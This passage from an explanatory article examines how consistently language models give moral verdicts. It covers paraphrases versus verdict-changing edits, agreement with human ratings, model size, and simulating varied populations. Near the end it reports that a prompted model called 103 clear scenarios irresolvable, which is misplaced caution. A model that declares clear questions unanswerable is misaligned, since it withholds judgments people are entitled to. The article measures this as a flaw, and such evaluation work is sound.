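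Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. CENTAUR, a version of that Llama model trained on data from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. A researcher who mistook these edits for paraphrases would have ranked GPT-4o-mini as the most consistent of the four models and people as less consistent than any of them.

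Some of the edits are a poor guide to whether a verdict should change. One scenario became a story about a man who stops his wife from leaving Earth and meeting aliens, and people's average rating near zero may just mean that they didn't know how to judge it. Replacing a runaway shelter with a fallout shelter hardly changes how good it is to volunteer there. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well distinguish "shame" from "shave". The method is still useful, and researchers can apply it to any model.

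In the invented data set, wording A could be paired with "My friend's partner is planning a surprise party for them. Should I tell my friend?" Nearly everyone would answer "no". If the model answers "yes" to both questions, one of the answers is wrong, just as one would be if the model gave different answers to a question and its true paraphrase.

A simple score for the combined test is the flip rate on verdict-changing edits minus the flip rate on paraphrases. A perfect judge scores 1. A model that always says "no" scores 0 because it never flips, and a model that answers at random scores 0 because it flips half the time on both. If the test used only paraphrases, the model that always says "no" would get a perfect result.

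### Agreement with people

When nobody can say which verdict is right, researchers often use people's judgments as the standard. As Nokhiz and colleagues point out, most studies of moral judgment in language models test whether the verdicts are plausible, not whether they are consistent, so few data sets can be used to compare the two.

People's inconsistency limits how closely any model can agree with them. If a person gives their usual verdict about 87% of the time, as people did on the harder kidney choices, a model that always predicts that verdict will match about 87% of their answers. Inconsistency also limits correlations. With a human retest correlation of 0.66, a noise-free model that matched each person's underlying views perfectly would correlate with their ratings from one session at only $\sqrt{0.66}$, or about 0.81.

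Consistency can also raise a model's agreement with individual people without improving its judgments. Suppose that 60% of people answer "yes" to a question. A model that always answers "yes" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time reproduces the split exactly but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of the time.

Averaging ratings over many people removes most of the instability and raises the ceiling on the correlation close to 1. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and average human ratings of 464 moral scenarios. On the 30 scenarios chosen for the editing experiment, the four models' correlations with people were all at least 0.97 before the edits and between 0.46 and 0.64 afterward. Agreement on familiar scenarios is therefore weak evidence of agreement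 once the details change.

Sauter and Schirmer reached a similar conclusion with a wider range of models. For each scenario in their survey, they classified people's choices as favoring the moral rule, favoring breaking it, or ambiguous, and they classified each model's choices the same way. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the scenarios, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on 35%. But when the scenarios emphasized suffering, the shifts in OpenHermes's choices matched the shifts in people's choices better than GPT-4o-mini's did, with rank correlations of 0.61 and 0.50. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 50% of the scenarios, but its correlation was 0.20. The survey had 20 scenarios, so correlations below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and the ranking of the models is uncertain.

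### Larger and newer models

Evidence from moral tests is mixed on whether more capable models give more consistent verdicts. SaGE scores for the OPT models rose with size on moral questions but fell slightly on HellaSwag. Costa and colleagues found no effect of size on stability under repeated sampling, and the model's family accounted for 96% of the variation. They attribute this to post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behavior, but families also differ in their original training data. The five recent models Madur tested all scored too close to perfect on paraphrases to show differences in capability.

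Newer models can also be more consistent because they respond less to all changes, including those that matter. Sauter and Schirmer found that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic reacted less than older ones to added suffering, family ties and stated benefits, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models reacted more. Whether the more consistent models judge better depends on whether those additions should affect the judgment.

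*Consistency Is Not Validity* found that a larger model judged arguments much more consistently than a smaller one, but with about the same accuracy when each settled on a winner. The study had two sizes of Gemma-4 judge 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments in both orders, and used people's quality ratings as the standard. The small model failed to settle on a winner in 33.5% of pairs, because its preference changed with the order or because it declared a tie. The larger model, with 31 billion parameters, failed to do so in only 10.7%. On the pairs that each model settled, the small model chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time and the large one 80.4%.

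Somebody who asks only once, however, can't tell which pairs the model would judge the same way in both orders. When a model reverses its preference, it is right in exactly one of the two orders, so each such pair can count as half right. Measured this way, the small model is 69% accurate and the large one 77%, and nearly all of the gain comes from greater consistency. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, but where right answers exist, a model that contradicts itself gives at least one wrong answer.

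The most capable models are still not fully consistent on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered them repeatedly. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat of every variant in a family.

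Part of that drop is arithmetic, since eight independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 78% of the time. The actual average is higher than 78%, even though the requirement covers at least eight answers, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families. These percentages can't be applied to moral advice, since the questions were chosen partly because at least one model had failed them, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

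A researcher could score correctness and consistency together by reporting the share of MoralChoice's clear scenarios in which a model chooses the better action on every run, under every wording and in both option orders. This share would exclude scenarios in which the model consistently chose the worse action, as well as those in which it chose the better action only most of the time.

### When verdicts ought to vary

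Moore and colleagues noted that consistency is the wrong goal for a model that simulates a varied population. The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tests models that stand in for survey respondents. On a set of value questions, people's answers agreed across paraphrases about 85% of the time. One model, Scout, reached about 90%, and the other eight reached 100%. The benchmark counts this as a departure from human behavior and recommends matching the human rate instead of maximizing consistency.

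People's answers also depend on option order. Reversing the options in a question about interest in politics lowered the share of people who chose one category by 4.4 percentage points. The effect was close to zero for three of the models and 10.6 points for Mistral. Both results are wrong if the model is meant to simulate people, because it should reproduce the human effect, but the effect should be zero if the model is meant to give advice.

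Sampling a model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking many people. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, cites work by Takemoto on self-driving car dilemmas, in which models' preferences were almost deterministic and people's were more graded. In *CogGym* (2026), a collection of experiments on human and machine cognition, repeated samples from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus, although models can predict the average human answer fairly well. *CogGym* therefore asks models to state how they expect people's answers to be distributed, which a model can do consistently while still conveying that people disagree.

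The same approach works for advice on open questions. If thoughtful people are split 60 to 40, explaining the disagreement every time informs all users. Giving the minority's verdict to 40% of users would reproduce the split, but each user would see only one side.

If a model has to pick a side on an open question, random variation between repeated samples is easier to defend than variation that depends on the phrasing. The average entropy within wordings can acceptably be high, but question-form consistency should stay close to 1. The invented model's overall 80% might look like reasonable uncertainty about a hard question, but its 100% under wording A and 30% under wording D do not, unless wording D changes the question.

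A model should also show more uncertainty on ambiguous dilemmas than on clear ones. One way to check this is to measure whether its verdicts vary more on dilemmas that divide people. Another is to let the model call a dilemma irresolvable and count how often it does so on ambiguous and on clear scenarios. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the original Gemma model recognized the ambiguity in 16.0% of ambiguous scenarios and called 5 of 587 clear ones irresolvable. With four random examples in the prompt, it recognized the ambiguity in 30.3% but called 103 clear scenarios irresolvable, so much of the added caution was misplaced. Training worked better here than on the advice posts. The trained model recognized ambiguity slightly more often than the original, in 19.1% of ambiguous scenarios, and called only three clear ones irresolvable.
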